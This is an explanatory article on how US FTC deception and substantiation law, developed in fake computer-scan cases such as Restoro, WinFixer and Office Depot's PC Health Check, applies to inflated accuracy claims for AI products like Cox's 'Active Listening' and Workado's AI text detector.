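# FTC cases against fake computer scans as a precedent for deceptive claims by AI products

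## What makes a claim deceptive under US law?

For two decades the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases against companies that use fake scans to sell computer repairs. A program inspects a computer and reports faults that don't exist, and the seller asks for money to remove them. The FTC alleged that the company Restoro did this. Suppose another company sells a phone app that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to identify wild mushrooms from photographs, and advertises it as "95% accurate", a figure ordinary buyers can't check. Does the law used against the scan sellers also apply to the app's seller?

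The FTC is the federal agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the US economy. Its main power over advertising comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The original Act of 1914 covered only unfair methods of competition, and the courts read those words narrowly. In 1931 the Supreme Court rejected a case against the seller of a thyroid-based "anti-fat remedy" because the FTC had shown no harm to a competitor, regardless of the drug's effect on the people who took it. Congress extended the Act to protect consumers directly in 1938, according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal. The drafters of 1914 had deliberately not listed forbidden practices because they saw "no limit to human inventiveness in this field". Congress again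 left the details to the FTC in 1938, so the same wording covers patent medicines, software and AI.

Unfairness and deception are separate charges. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of the standard, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception requires no such weighing, and it is the natural charge when a seller has told buyers something untrue.

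### The three elements

The FTC's (1983) *Policy Statement on Deception* sets out three elements. First, something the seller represents, leaves out or does must be likely to mislead people. Second, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer who behaves reasonably in the situation. Third, the point must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The statement, a letter to Congress, drew together decades of decided cases. Two commissioners dissented, but a federal appeals court cited the statement with approval in 1992, as the FTC attorney Lesley Fair (2019) notes, and the FTC (2016) restated the test in nearly the same words.

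A representation can be express (stated outright) or implied (suggested). Because an express claim is stated outright, the FTC needs no further proof of what "95% accurate" conveyed to buyers. Listerine's label made an implied claim. It carried the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC held that the two lines together conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. If the mushroom company's advertisement showed a family frying what the app had just identified, the picture would imply that people can safely rely on the app to decide what to eat, even if the advertisement never mentioned safety.

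If an advertisement clearly implies a claim, the commissioners can identify it by reading the advertisement. Otherwise they need outside evidence, such as expert testimony, surveys or copy tests, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took it to mean. In a 1976 case about souvenirs sold in Alaska, the Commission dismissed its own staff's complaint because the staff had not shown that buyers thought the unmarked goods were native handiwork. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that suppress accuracy in their systems. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) objects that the agency lacked similar evidence, because it inferred one industry-wide promise from the varied marketing of several companies without surveys or copy tests. This objection does not apply to a company that states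 a specific number in its advertising.

A seller can also deceive by omission. For example, a dealer might sell a late-model used car at close to list price without mentioning earlier use that may have lowered its value, leaving the buyer with a false belief about the car. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if it leaves a misleading impression; it isn't enough that the missing fact would have helped the buyer. The agency does not have to show that the seller fooled any customer, because the test is whether the practice is *likely* to mislead.

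A seller is liable when a significant minority of reasonable consumers would come away with a false belief. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers are not liable for unreasonable misreadings. In the Commission's stock example, from 1963, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but American bakers may still sell it under that name. The Commission also considers the intended audience. It judges an advertisement for a cancer cure by how it would affect an ordinary terminally ill person, and a drug advertisement in a medical journal by how doctors would understand it, given what they know. By the same logic, an accuracy score might be harmless in a brochure for machine-learning engineers but misleading on a shop page.

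The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it creates, considering "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", a court's phrase that the agency adopted. Fine print therefore rarely cures a misleading headline. Many readers see only the headline, and in a case against the grocery chain Giant Food, the hearing examiner found that very few people, if any, had read the small disclaimer. Even correcting a false claim before the sale can be too late if the claim is what first attracted the buyer. In one exception, the FTC once excused a misleading headline for a contest because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it.

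AI companies rely heavily on small print of this kind. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that also criticized the 2026 proposal, collected examples. OpenAI warns in its terms that outputs "may not always be accurate", and Anthropic tells users in its terms not to rely on outputs without confirming them independently. ICLE cites these warnings as evidence that the major providers never promised perfect accuracy. That is a fair answer to a charge that they did, but it would do little to help the mushroom company. Sayyed, another critic of the proposal, accepts that a disclaimer deep in the terms of service does not undo a prominent claim to the contrary.

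A claim can be deceptive even if the seller did not mean to deceive anyone. In *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a case about pomegranate juice, the company's former president argued that the FTC had never proved he knew the advertisements were misleading. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the FTC did not have to prove this because it was seeking only an order to stop. Courts have required proof of knowledge when the FTC seeks money from an individual. Intent can still serve as evidence. If the FTC shows that a seller meant to convey a particular message, it can presume that consumers reasonably read the advertisement that way and that the message was material.

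Materiality is seldom hard to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that companies do not pay to advertise things buyers don't care about. It also presumes materiality for claims about health, safety, cost and whether the product works. A seller may offer evidence to rebut the presumption. For other implied claims, the agency may need proof, which can be as simple as showing that the product with the advertised feature costs more than one without it. A claim can be material even if buyers' preferences are not sensible. Because the Commission treats materiality and injury as the same concept, it would not have to find anyone the mushroom app had poisoned. It would only have to show that people would probably have chosen differently had they known the truth.

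Under the 1983 statement, the FTC looks closely before it files a complaint about a product that is inexpensive, bought often and easy for buyers to judge, because a seller who needs repeat customers has little reason to lie. Sayyed argues that many chatbots fit this description because they are inexpensive, constantly used and subject to public benchmarks, though he grants that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. Such outputs are common. A person who asks an app whether a mushroom is edible usually asks because they can't tell, just as a computer owner pays for a scan because they can't inspect the machine themselves.

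Puffery is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to take as fact, so the law does not treat it as deceptive. The Commission rejected the puffery defense for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle" because the phrase made other exaggerated claims more believable. Lawyers now dispute which AI slogans the defense protects.

### Evidence the seller must hold in advance

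A seller can break the law by making a claim that no one has shown to be false. The rule comes from a case the FTC brought against the drug company Pfizer over Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Pfizer had advertised that the product would anesthetize nerves in sunburned skin, and the FTC argued that the company had no scientific basis for its claims. In its 1972 opinion, the Commission announced that a seller needs a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before making it, and that running the claim without one is unlawful whether or not the product works. Lawyers call the evidence that provides this basis "substantiation".

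An objective advertising claim can be deceptive even if it is true, if the company had no grounds for making it. The FTC first based its rule against unsupported claims on unfairness, according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*. It later argued that such claims are also deceptive, because a company that makes an objective claim also tells buyers, usually implicitly, that it has grounds for it. If it has none, that second message is false even if the claim itself turns out to be true. The FTC (1984) adopted this reasoning in its policy statement on advertising substantiation and added that the second message is material, since people would rely less on a claim if they knew the seller was guessing.

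The amount of evidence required depends on six factors, which lawyers still call the Pfizer factors. Here is how each one applies to the mushroom app.

| Factor | The mushroom app |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A precise figure, which sounds like the result of a measurement |
| Type of product | A tool that people consult before eating what they have picked |
| Consequences of a false claim | Poisoning |
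| Benefits of a truthful claim | Foragers can pick a better app over a worse one |
| Cost of developing the evidence | Modest: photographs of specimens that an expert has identified |
| Amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable | Probably a test on photographs the developers never used in training, with poisonous lookalikes among them |

The FTC would expect a good deal of evidence because an error could kill and a proper test is affordable. An app that names garden flowers could advertise the same figure with less evidence. The factors can also favor a more lenient standard when testing is very expensive and the information is valuable, because too strict a standard would keep true claims off the market.

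Suppose the mushroom company began advertising "95% accurate" in March, having tested the app only on sixty of the photographs its developers had trained it on. A good score on those photographs shows little, since the app may have memorized the answers. The FTC sends a nonpublic letter asking what evidence the company had, and the company hands over its sixty photographs. Nobody has tested the app properly yet, so it may be right 95% of the time, but the advertisement is unlawful even if it is.

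In September a university runs a careful test and finds the app 96% accurate. The company still broke the law in March, but the later result can change how the FTC responds. Under the 1984 statement, the FTC may use such evidence to decide that a case is not worth bringing, to judge whether the original testing was better than it looked, or to write a narrower order. It will not let a company create new evidence to replace evidence it never had. These rules apply when the FTC charges that the seller lacked substantiation. If the FTC charges instead that the claim is *false*, it has to show that the app is less than 95% accurate, and the date of the evidence no longer matters.

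The FTC needs a test, its own or someone else's, to show that a claim is false, but it can start with the seller's files to show that the claim lacked substantiation. This difference matters considerably for a product whose accuracy is hard for outsiders to measure.

### Claims that proof exists

Some advertisements make establishment claims, such as "tests show" or "clinically proven", which tell buyers that a certain kind or amount of proof exists. The FTC generally does not apply the Pfizer factors to these claims. A seller that names a specific kind of proof must have exactly that proof. A seller that says or implies more generally that science has settled the matter needs evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientific community.

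POM Wonderful, the company in the 2015 case, spent more than $35 million, together with its owners and an affiliated company, on over a hundred studies at 44 institutions, but its advertisements misrepresented the research. Between 2003 and 2010, the company told consumers that its pomegranate products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. It advertised a 30% decrease in arterial plaque, based on a study in which ten patients drank the juice and nine did not. Two larger, randomized, placebo-controlled trials, with 73 and 289 patients, later found no significant difference in artery wall thickness between the juice and placebo groups. POM kept using the 30% figure, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009, and did not mention the later trials.

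POM advertised only the more favorable of two results from the erectile dysfunction study. On a one-question survey, the juice did better, with a p-value of 0.058. If the juice had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% cutoff. POM left out the result from a fifteen-question measure that researchers had validated. That measure showed no sign of an effect, with a p-value of 0.72.

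POM argued that accurately referring to a study is not a claim of clinical proof. The D.C. Circuit agreed that such a reference does not always imply proof, but found that these advertisements had presented the results as convincing. Medical symbols, journal citations and mentions of the millions spent on research added to that impression. Calling a study "preliminary" or "promising" did not help, since the Commission had reasonably seen such adjectives as positive spin. POM also complained that randomized trials cost too much to demand of a fruit juice company. The court answered that POM could have made a weaker claim and stated plainly how limited the evidence was.

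The company did win one point. The FTC had ordered it to have at least two randomized trials before making any future disease claim, but the D.C. Circuit reduced this to one under the First Amendment. The court reasoned that a single large, well-run trial might settle a question, in which case a blanket rule of two could keep useful, truthful information from the public.

Most of this applies to products other than juice. If the mushroom company advertises that "laboratory tests show 95% accuracy", it must be able to produce laboratory tests that show it, and favorable customer reviews are not a substitute. A developer that ran its model on ten benchmarks and advertised the best score as typical would be in much the same position as POM. The Commission had complained of material omissions that consumers "cannot verify independently", and buyers of an AI model can seldom find out about the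 other nine scores either.

### Where the FTC brings its cases

POM's case began as an administrative case, in which the Commission issues a complaint, an administrative law judge holds a trial, and the commissioners hear any appeal and can order the company to stop. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The FTC can also sue in a federal district court under Section 13(b) of the Act, where a judge decides whether to grant an injunction. The FTC has used both routes against AI products, as Sayyed records. It issued an administrative order in August 2025 against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, and it took its case against Evolv, a maker of weapons scanners, to a federal court in Massachusetts in November 2024. The choice of route also affects how much money the agency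 can recover.

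## How did fake computer scans work, and how did the FTC prove its cases?

The FTC took its main cases against fake scans to federal court. In March 2024 it sued Restoro Cyprus Limited and Reimage Cyprus Limited, two companies with common owners that sold computer repair to Americans. Their products are known as scareware, which is software or pop-ups that report invented or exaggerated computer faults to sell a repair. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) describes each stage of the sale and the agency's own test of the scan. The two companies agreed to pay $26 million, and the FTC filed the settlement with the complaint. No court weighed the evidence, so the FTC's claims remain allegations, though it drew many of them from the companies' own emails and reports.

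### From a free scan to a $499 repair

The sale often began with a pop-up while someone was browsing the internet. One from early 2020 displayed a warning that the computer had three viruses. The pop-ups carried instructions to run a scan or an update within a couple of minutes to avoid harm, and some used the Windows logo without permission. Other customers came through search advertisements for a free scan and a two-minute repair. The companies had not examined the computer when a pop-up appeared and did not know what, if anything, was wrong with it.

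Clicking the button started the free scan, which listed hundreds of "issues" and offered to repair them. The repair button led to a sales page, where the software cost between $27 and $58. After paying, the buyer received a phone number to call to "activate" the purchase.

The telemarketer who answered asked the buyer to install a program that gave remote access to the computer, then pointed out supposed errors and viruses. The telemarketer said the new software could not fix them alone, but a technician could for $199.99 ("Silver" plan), $299.99 ("Gold") or $499.99 ("Platinum"). By then the buyer had seen the supposed faults in a pop-up and a scan and heard about them over the telephone, which may have felt like three separate opinions even though all three came from the same seller.

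### The clean-computer test

Between May and August 2022, FTC investigators posed as customers and made four purchases, two of each brand. They used a computer that had no performance or security problems and already had an antivirus program installed. A clean-computer test like this checks whether a scanner reports faults on a computer known to have none.

It did so every time. On June 29 the Restoro scan reported 552 issues in need of repair, and on August 3 the Reimage scan reported 1,244. The scans sorted these issues into categories such as "Junk files", "Crashed Programs" and "Broken Registry issues" (the registry is the database where Windows keeps its settings). After all four purchases, the investigators had to call the activation number, and the telemarketers tried to sell them a technician's services.

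The investigators only had to know beforehand that their computer was healthy, because any serious fault the scan reported would then be false. They did not need the program's source code or an explanation of how it worked.

The test has limits. Almost every computer holds temporary files that a seller could call junk, so the companies might have argued that some of the 1,244 items really existed. The FTC also tested only one computer, and Restoro's website offered a scan "powered by Reimage", so the four purchases may be repeated trials of one product on one machine. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the scan "inevitably" found problems, whatever the computer's condition, but wrote "typically" in its press release. The four purchases are consistent with either word, and the agency could have won with the weaker one because a practice only has to be likely to mislead.

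### How a true log supported a false diagnosis

The telemarketers often relied on genuine data. They opened Event Viewer, a built-in Windows tool that displays a log of system activity, and pointed to its long list of errors and warnings. A healthy computer produces such entries all the time, for example when someone mistypes a password, and they seldom mean that anything needs repair.

They similarly misused VirusTotal, a service that checks a file against many antivirus programs at once. On the August 3 call, the first screen showed a count of zero and the word "undetected", meaning none of those programs had found anything. The telemarketer then switched to a tab called "relations" and circled several detections in red. According to the FTC, those detections came from other people's computers.

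The telemarketer finished by typing a summary into a blank Notepad page and highlighting two claims: that the computer had 310 critical events, errors and warnings, and that it had four viruses. The count of 310 may well have matched the log, but it was deceptive because the telemarketer presented routine events as faults.

The telemarketers also hedged some of their claims. One told an investigator that the computer "might have been infected" and that all the threats had to be removed. The word "might" does little to soften a recommendation to pay several hundred dollars for their removal, just as "promising" did little to soften POM's claims.

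The companies appear to have understood what the logs meant. In October 2022, the manager of their call center wrote to the telemarketers that every normal home computer logs many errors and that this does not show a problem. In the same document, the manager allowed the telemarketers to tell customers that errors and warnings were "accumulating or piling up".

### Why the FTC pleaded three alternatives

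In Count I of its complaint, the FTC alleges that the companies told consumers they had found performance or security issues on the consumers' computers, and that these statements were "false, misleading, or were not substantiated at the time the representations were made". Any one of the three would make the statements deceptive, and each covers cases that the other two do not.

The scan falsely reported faults on the investigators' computer, which had none. The FTC could prove this directly because it had chosen the computer. It could not examine all the other customers' computers, some of which surely did have viruses.

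The Event Viewer calls are easier to describe as "misleading" than as false. If a telemarketer says that the log contains 310 errors and warnings, and it does, the statement is true, but the customer still believes that the computer is failing. If the law had covered only false statements, the companies could have defended each sentence separately and ignored the impression that the whole call created.

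The pop-ups show why the FTC also alleged a lack of substantiation. If a pop-up warned a thousand people about viruses and a hundred of them had one, the warning would be true for those hundred but still unsupported, because the companies had not checked their computers. The FTC could therefore challenge the warning without working out which customers had healthy computers.

In a second count, under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, the FTC alleged only false or misleading statements, which is how that rule describes the offense.

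### What the companies knew

The FTC did not need to prove knowledge to stop the companies, but it spent several pages of the complaint on warnings they had received. Courts grant injunctions against conduct that is continuing or likely to resume, and the agency argued that companies that had continued despite years of warnings might do so again.

In October 2018 AppEsteem, a firm that the defendants had hired to certify their services, warned a sales adviser at the companies that it had called Reimage's call center and found practices that justified listing Reimage as a "Deceptor" on its public website. It attached a report with screenshots of an agent using Event Viewer to show errors and warnings, and noted that the agent was a salesperson, not a diagnostician. The adviser and the head of services forwarded the emails to Reimage's chief executive, and the head of services added that the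 practice was "part of our DNA". FTC investigators saw the same technique on their own call almost four years later.

Banks and payment companies had also noticed high rates of chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card charge that the customer disputes. BlueSnap, which processed payments for Reimage, treated a chargeback rate above 1% as a problem. Reimage's monthly rate ranged from 1.62% to 4.26% between November 2018 and May 2019. BlueSnap eventually charged Reimage $135 for each chargeback, more than twice the price of the most expensive software plan. In December 2020, a company that handled Restoro's PayPal charges had a rate of 3.8%, while Visa's threshold was 0.9%.

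Customers also complained directly, and Reimage's chief executive received regular reports on their complaints. There were 203 in the first week of March 2020, and at least 34 of those customers said the software had damaged their computers. In one week of February 2022 there were 281, and about 40% of those customers said the software had fixed nothing. The FTC does not give the number of sales in either week, so these figures do not show how common the problems were. Complaints and chargebacks are also weaker evidence than AppEsteem's report, because people demand refunds for many reasons, including buying a poor product that the seller described honestly. But they do show that the companies had reason to check what their sales staff were doing.

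Others were more specific. In March 2020 Visa objected to a pop-up that warned of a Trojan virus and led to a telemarketer, and a billing company passed the objection on to the chief executive under the subject line "Visa Concerns – Urgent". Later that year a telephone company reported that scammers were using one of the support numbers. The defendants did not address the accusation, but replied that the number belonged to Reimage's call center in the Philippines and that the center was fully registered and licensed.

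### Two earlier cases

The FTC had already sued a much larger scareware business in December 2008: Innovative Marketing, a Belize company with offices in Kiev that sold programs such as WinFixer and DriveCleaner. The FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) alleged that the company's internet advertisements displayed a "system scan" that always found something dangerous. People who downloaded the program saw a second scan with many of the same warnings and an offer to fix everything for $39.95 or more. Over a million people paid. Advertisements for one program, AdvancedCleaner, displayed pornographic pictures and claimed to have found them on the viewer's computer.

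Because no scan had taken place, the FTC could plead simply that the claims were false and misleading, without adding the alternative it used in 2024, that they were unsubstantiated. In 2006, some partners of MyGeek, an advertising network, refused to run advertisements for antivirus products. The FTC also had emails showing that Kristy Ross, who bought advertising for Innovative Marketing, offered to keep those partners' own adware (software that displays unwanted advertisements) off the list of threats if they changed their minds.

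After MyGeek stopped accepting its advertisements in 2007, Innovative Marketing set up sham agencies to get them past screeners. The agencies claimed to represent well-known organizations, including Travelocity and the charity Oxfam, and their advertisements contained hidden code that checked the viewer's network address. Staff at the advertising network saw an ordinary banner and approved it, while other viewers, including visitors to the websites of Major League Baseball and *The Economist*, landed on a fake scan. An inspector at a known address would have found nothing wrong, which is a good reason for investigators to pose as ordinary customers, as the FTC's did in 2022.

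The court issued a temporary restraining order the day the FTC filed its complaint and a preliminary injunction thirteen days later (FTC, 2009). According to the FTC, most of the defendants settled or never answered the charges. Only Ross fought the case to a judgment.

Office Depot was a different kind of defendant, a national chain that people trusted. From 2009 to 2016, Office Depot and OfficeMax, which merged in 2013, offered customers free computer checks with a program called PC Health Check. Support.com, a software company, supplied the program and carried out the repairs remotely, and the companies shared the proceeds. The FTC called the program a "sales tool" in its 2019 complaint, reproduced in Deceptive Patterns' *Federal Trade Commission v. Office Depot* (2019).

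The first screen listed four problems for the customer to tick if the computer had them: frequent pop-ups, slowness, virus warnings or frequent crashes. If the customer ticked even one box, the program reported symptoms of malware (harmful software such as viruses). It also displayed a "Quick Malware Scan", but the FTC explained that the scan had no effect on the diagnosis, which came from the ticked box. Repairs could cost hundreds of dollars. The Washington State Attorney General put the typical price at $150 to $200 in *An estimated 14,000 Washingtonians paid for repair services they may not have needed*.

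Store employees found the flaw years before the FTC sued. In 2012 an OfficeMax employee told corporate managers that the program reported malware symptoms on a computer that "doesn't have anything wrong with it", and wrote, "I cannot justify lying to a customer". Office Depot told its staff to keep running the program and to turn at least half of the checks into sales. It stopped running the program only in late 2016, after a Seattle-area television station reported that stores were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers.

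The television report was another clean-computer test, though a new computer is not guaranteed to be clean. The FTC had stronger evidence because it knew the rule the program followed. Without examining any customer's computer, it could show that the diagnosis came from the checkbox. Knowing the rule also avoided a weakness of the test, which would not have triggered the false report if the investigator had left all four boxes blank.

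According to the FTC, Office Depot paid $25 million and Support.com paid $10 million to settle. The FTC charged Support.com with supplying Office Depot with the means to deceive customers, though Support.com's staff did not give customers the false results in the stores.

### Cases since Restoro

The FTC does not appear to have sued another seller of fake virus scans in 2025 or 2026, but it did pursue Paddle, a British payment company that had helped Restoro and Reimage collect payments. In June 2025 Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and to stop processing payments for tech support telemarketers, according to the FTC (2025).

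Paddle charged customers' cards under its own name and pooled the sales of thousands of unrelated software companies in the same accounts. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that this made it harder for banks and card networks to see which seller was generating the disputes. A chargeback rate of 4% stands out in a seller's own account but can go unnoticed in an account shared with companies whose customers are satisfied. Paddle replied that the case concerned two of the 6,000 companies it served, that Restoro and Reimage had bypassed its controls, and that it had not processed any payments for deceptive telemarketing.

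The closest 2026 case to the fake scans is the FTC's October suit against Digital Forensics Corporation, several related companies and their owner, Dmitry Belkin. They sold help to victims of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish someone's intimate pictures unless the victim pays. Johnson (2026) reports in *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services* that customers paid between $1,499 and $20,000 for a first package that included tracing the criminal's location. The FTC alleges that the companies used coordinates they had saved in advance and made up transcripts of conversations. The companies then pressed customers to spend thousands of dollars more on a second package, for monitoring that the FTC says they never carried out.

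Saved coordinates resemble a predetermined scan result because the customer receives what looks like a finding, although nobody has traced anyone. The case is at an early stage. According to the FTC (2026), a federal court has temporarily halted the business at the agency's request.

### What a fixed result tells a buyer

Suppose a thousand people each scan their computer, and that 100 of the computers are infected and 900 are clean. The table compares a scan that always reports an infection with one that catches 90% of infections and gives false alarms on 5% of clean computers.

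| | Scan that always reports infection | Working scan |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers reported as infected | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Clean computers reported as infected | 900 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance that a computer reported as infected really is | 100 of 1,000, or 10% | 90 of 135, or about 67% |
| Chance that a computer reported as clean has an infection | No computer gets this result | 10 of 865, or about 1% |

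Before the scan, each owner's computer has a 10% chance of being infected. After a warning from the working scan, the chance is about 67%, which is high enough to justify paying for a closer look. After a warning from the fixed scan, the chance is still 10%, so the owner has learned nothing. But the owner may feel nearly certain that the computer is infected, and the seller makes money from that mistaken belief.

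Because the fixed scan reports an infection on every computer, it catches every real one. Its seller could truthfully advertise that it "detects 100% of viruses", and it would get a perfect score on a test that used only infected computers. Someone has to run it on a clean computer to show that it is fake.

Testing only clean computers can be enough to show that a scan's warnings are uninformative. A warning is informative only if the scan gives it more often for infected computers than for clean ones, which is impossible if every clean computer gets the warning.

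Four purchases can make an innocent explanation unlikely, though they cannot establish that a scan *always* gives false alarms. If a scan gave false alarms on 5% of clean computers, the chance of four in a row on four unrelated computers would be 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The FTC's evidence was weaker because the agency used a single computer, where a software fault that affected one scan would probably affect the next. The agency also had AppEsteem's report, the call center's instructions and the hundreds of issues that each scan reported.

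PC Health Check is slightly more complicated because its result did vary. People whose computers crash may be more likely to have a virus. If 10% of computers were infected, and infected computers were twice as likely as clean ones to have one of the four symptoms, a tick would raise the chance of infection to about 18%. However, the customer knew about the crashes before walking into the store, and the program presented that information as something the scan had discovered.

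### Why these cases were easy to prove

The scan cases depended on facts that could be checked, such as whether a computer had a virus. Experts may argue about junk files, but they can usually agree that a particular machine is healthy. The business worked because ordinary customers couldn't make that judgment, but the FTC could make it by preparing the computer itself.

The reported result also did not depend on the computer's condition. When a result comes from a checkbox, or from no scan at all, there is little room to argue about the scanner's quality. If Restoro had sold a real but mediocre scanner that raised false alarms on 20% of clean computers, the FTC would have had to test many machines to measure that rate, and the two sides could have argued about which machines were typical and how many errors were acceptable.

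Testing was also cheap. Four copies of Restoro's most expensive software plan would have cost $232, and the investigators needed only one computer and a telephone. An OfficeMax employee and a local television station each exposed PC Health Check with even fewer resources. None of them needed the seller's cooperation, because anyone could obtain the product and see what a customer saw.

Finally, the false report led directly to a sale. The scan listed the faults, and the next button offered to repair them for a stated price. People wouldn't pay to remove a virus unless they believed they had one, so the FTC easily showed that the claim mattered to buyers. It could also use their payments as a starting point for measuring their loss.

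## What has the FTC done about AI products that do not perform as advertised?

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which sold an automated substitute for a lawyer, and one against Rytr, which sold a writing tool. The agency's leadership changed a few months later, but the cases continued. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 that involved AI washing, which means exaggerating what a product's AI does or falsely claiming that it uses AI. Many of the recent cases concern claims made to businesses, which the FTC holds to the same standards as advertising to consumers.

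Some sellers had no product of the kind they described, and their cases most closely resemble the fake scans. Others had a product that worked to some extent, so the FTC had to show that an advertised figure was wrong or that nobody had tested the claim properly.

### A service that never listened

In 2023 Cox Media Group, based in Atlanta, began selling small businesses a marketing service called "Active Listening". Cox said on its website that the service picked out likely customers from conversations near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI", the company wrote. Its sales pitch included the question "Where do you want us to listen?" A roofer, for example, could expect a weekly list of local people who had recently talked about needing a new roof.

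According to the FTC's final complaint of August 2026, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the service used no voice data. Cox was taking ordinary email lists of the kind data brokers compile and reselling them at a large markup. A smaller firm, MindSift, supplied the service for Cox to sell under its own name.

The Cox case closely resembles the fake scan case. Innovative Marketing's advertisements displayed the results of a scan that had not taken place, and Cox's customers received lists of people whom nobody had overheard. The FTC also pleaded the two cases the same way, alleging simply that the claims were false or misleading.

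Buyers would have found the deception hard to detect, because a list of email addresses looks the same whether it comes from a microphone or a broker. An investigator could have talked about roofs near a phone and waited for a roofer to get in touch, but hearing from no one would have proved little, since a real service might miss most conversations. It was easier to establish where the lists came from. Customers could also check Cox's claims about location themselves. Cox had offered to find people within, say, ten miles of Orlando, but its lists contained names from across the country, and only a fraction were near the customer.

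When customers doubted the service, Cox coached its employees to say that its sources included Amazon, Google and Samsung, and that almost every app asks for access to the microphone. Many apps do ask for it, but that doesn't show that Cox received any recordings. Restoro's telemarketers had also used a genuine Windows log to support a false diagnosis.

Cox also told customers that the people it claimed to overhear had "opted in" by accepting the terms of service of their apps and devices. The FTC treated this as another false claim. It added that if the service had worked, collecting voice data based on those terms would have violated Section 5.

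The FTC proposed orders against Cox, MindSift and a third firm, 1010 Digital Works, in May 2026, and MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026) reported the final versions on August 27. They are consent orders, which are settlements that bind a company to stated conduct. Under the FTC's proposed *Decision and Order*, Cox neither admits nor denies the allegations, and for twenty years it must not misrepresent the features of its marketing services. The FTC also charged MindSift and 1010 Digital with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, because they had supplied sales pitches and answers to customers' questions.

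### A 98% score from a different test

Workado, an Arizona company, offered a real product called AI Content Detector, which estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text and highlighted suspicious sentences in red or orange. The company advertised the detector as 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places, until June 2024. For about a year it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

Somewhat like a company that uses a scan to sell repairs, Workado warned that text its detector flagged might rank lower in search results or get a worse grade from a professor, then suggested using its paraphrasing tool "to fix it". It also presented one kind of mistake as a strength, telling customers that the detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". The FTC's single charge concerned the detector's advertised accuracy, not its individual reports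 or the paraphrasing tool.

For a bachelor's thesis, two students in Norway built the AI model behind Workado's detector and posted it online for anyone to use. In Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students say they trained their academic detectors on 20,000 research abstracts. Half were by people and half by ChatGPT, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Workado told customers that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, but the company used the academic version. The students had also posted a version trained on introductions to Wikipedia articles, which was 99.8% accurate on text of that kind.

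Three figures from the students' tests appear in the complaint, and they measure different things:

- **98.3%** is the model's accuracy on academic text, meaning the share of all the texts, human and AI, that it classified correctly.
- **74.5%** is the students' best accuracy result on a mixture of human and AI text that was not academic.
- **53.2%** is the share of the AI-written texts, again not academic, that the model recognized as AI-written.

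Workado advertised the 98.3% figure for marketing copy and other everyday writing, but had not tested the detector on such writing. It also named Claude, Bard and GPT-4 in its advertisements, though the students had trained the model only on ChatGPT's output.

The FTC was less careful in its press release than in its complaint. It described 53% as the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Anyone who took this literally would overestimate the danger to people who write their own work.

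Workado's detector was 53.2% accurate on AI-written text and 74.5% accurate overall, so it must have been more accurate on human writing. If a detector is 98% accurate on human writing, it wrongly flags 20 of every 1,000 essays written by people. At 53% accuracy it would wrongly flag 470, though Workado's detector would flag fewer than that because it did better on human writing.

If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the overall accuracy of 74.5% is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of text. With a rate of 53.2% on AI texts, the rate on human texts would have to be 95.8%. The detector would then wrongly flag about 42 of the 1,000 human essays, rather than 470.

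Sivesind and Winje report that this type of detector recognized 99.7% of AI-written research abstracts, and that 96.8% of the abstracts it flagged were AI-written. Given 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written abstracts, it would catch 997 of the AI-written ones and wrongly flag 33 of the human-written ones. The table compares these results with the advertisement.

| | As advertised (98%, errors equal) | Research abstracts | Other text (estimate) |
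|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts wrongly flagged, of 1,000 | 20 | 33 | 42 |
| AI texts missed, of 1,000 | 20 | 3 | 468 |

The detector wrongly flagged human text about as often in ordinary writing as in abstracts, but it missed nearly half of the AI text in ordinary writing and almost none in abstracts. These misses badly misled Workado's main customers, marketers who wanted to know whether anyone would recognize their copy as AI-written. If half of all texts were AI-written, a text that the detector labeled human would still have about a one-in-three chance of being AI-written.

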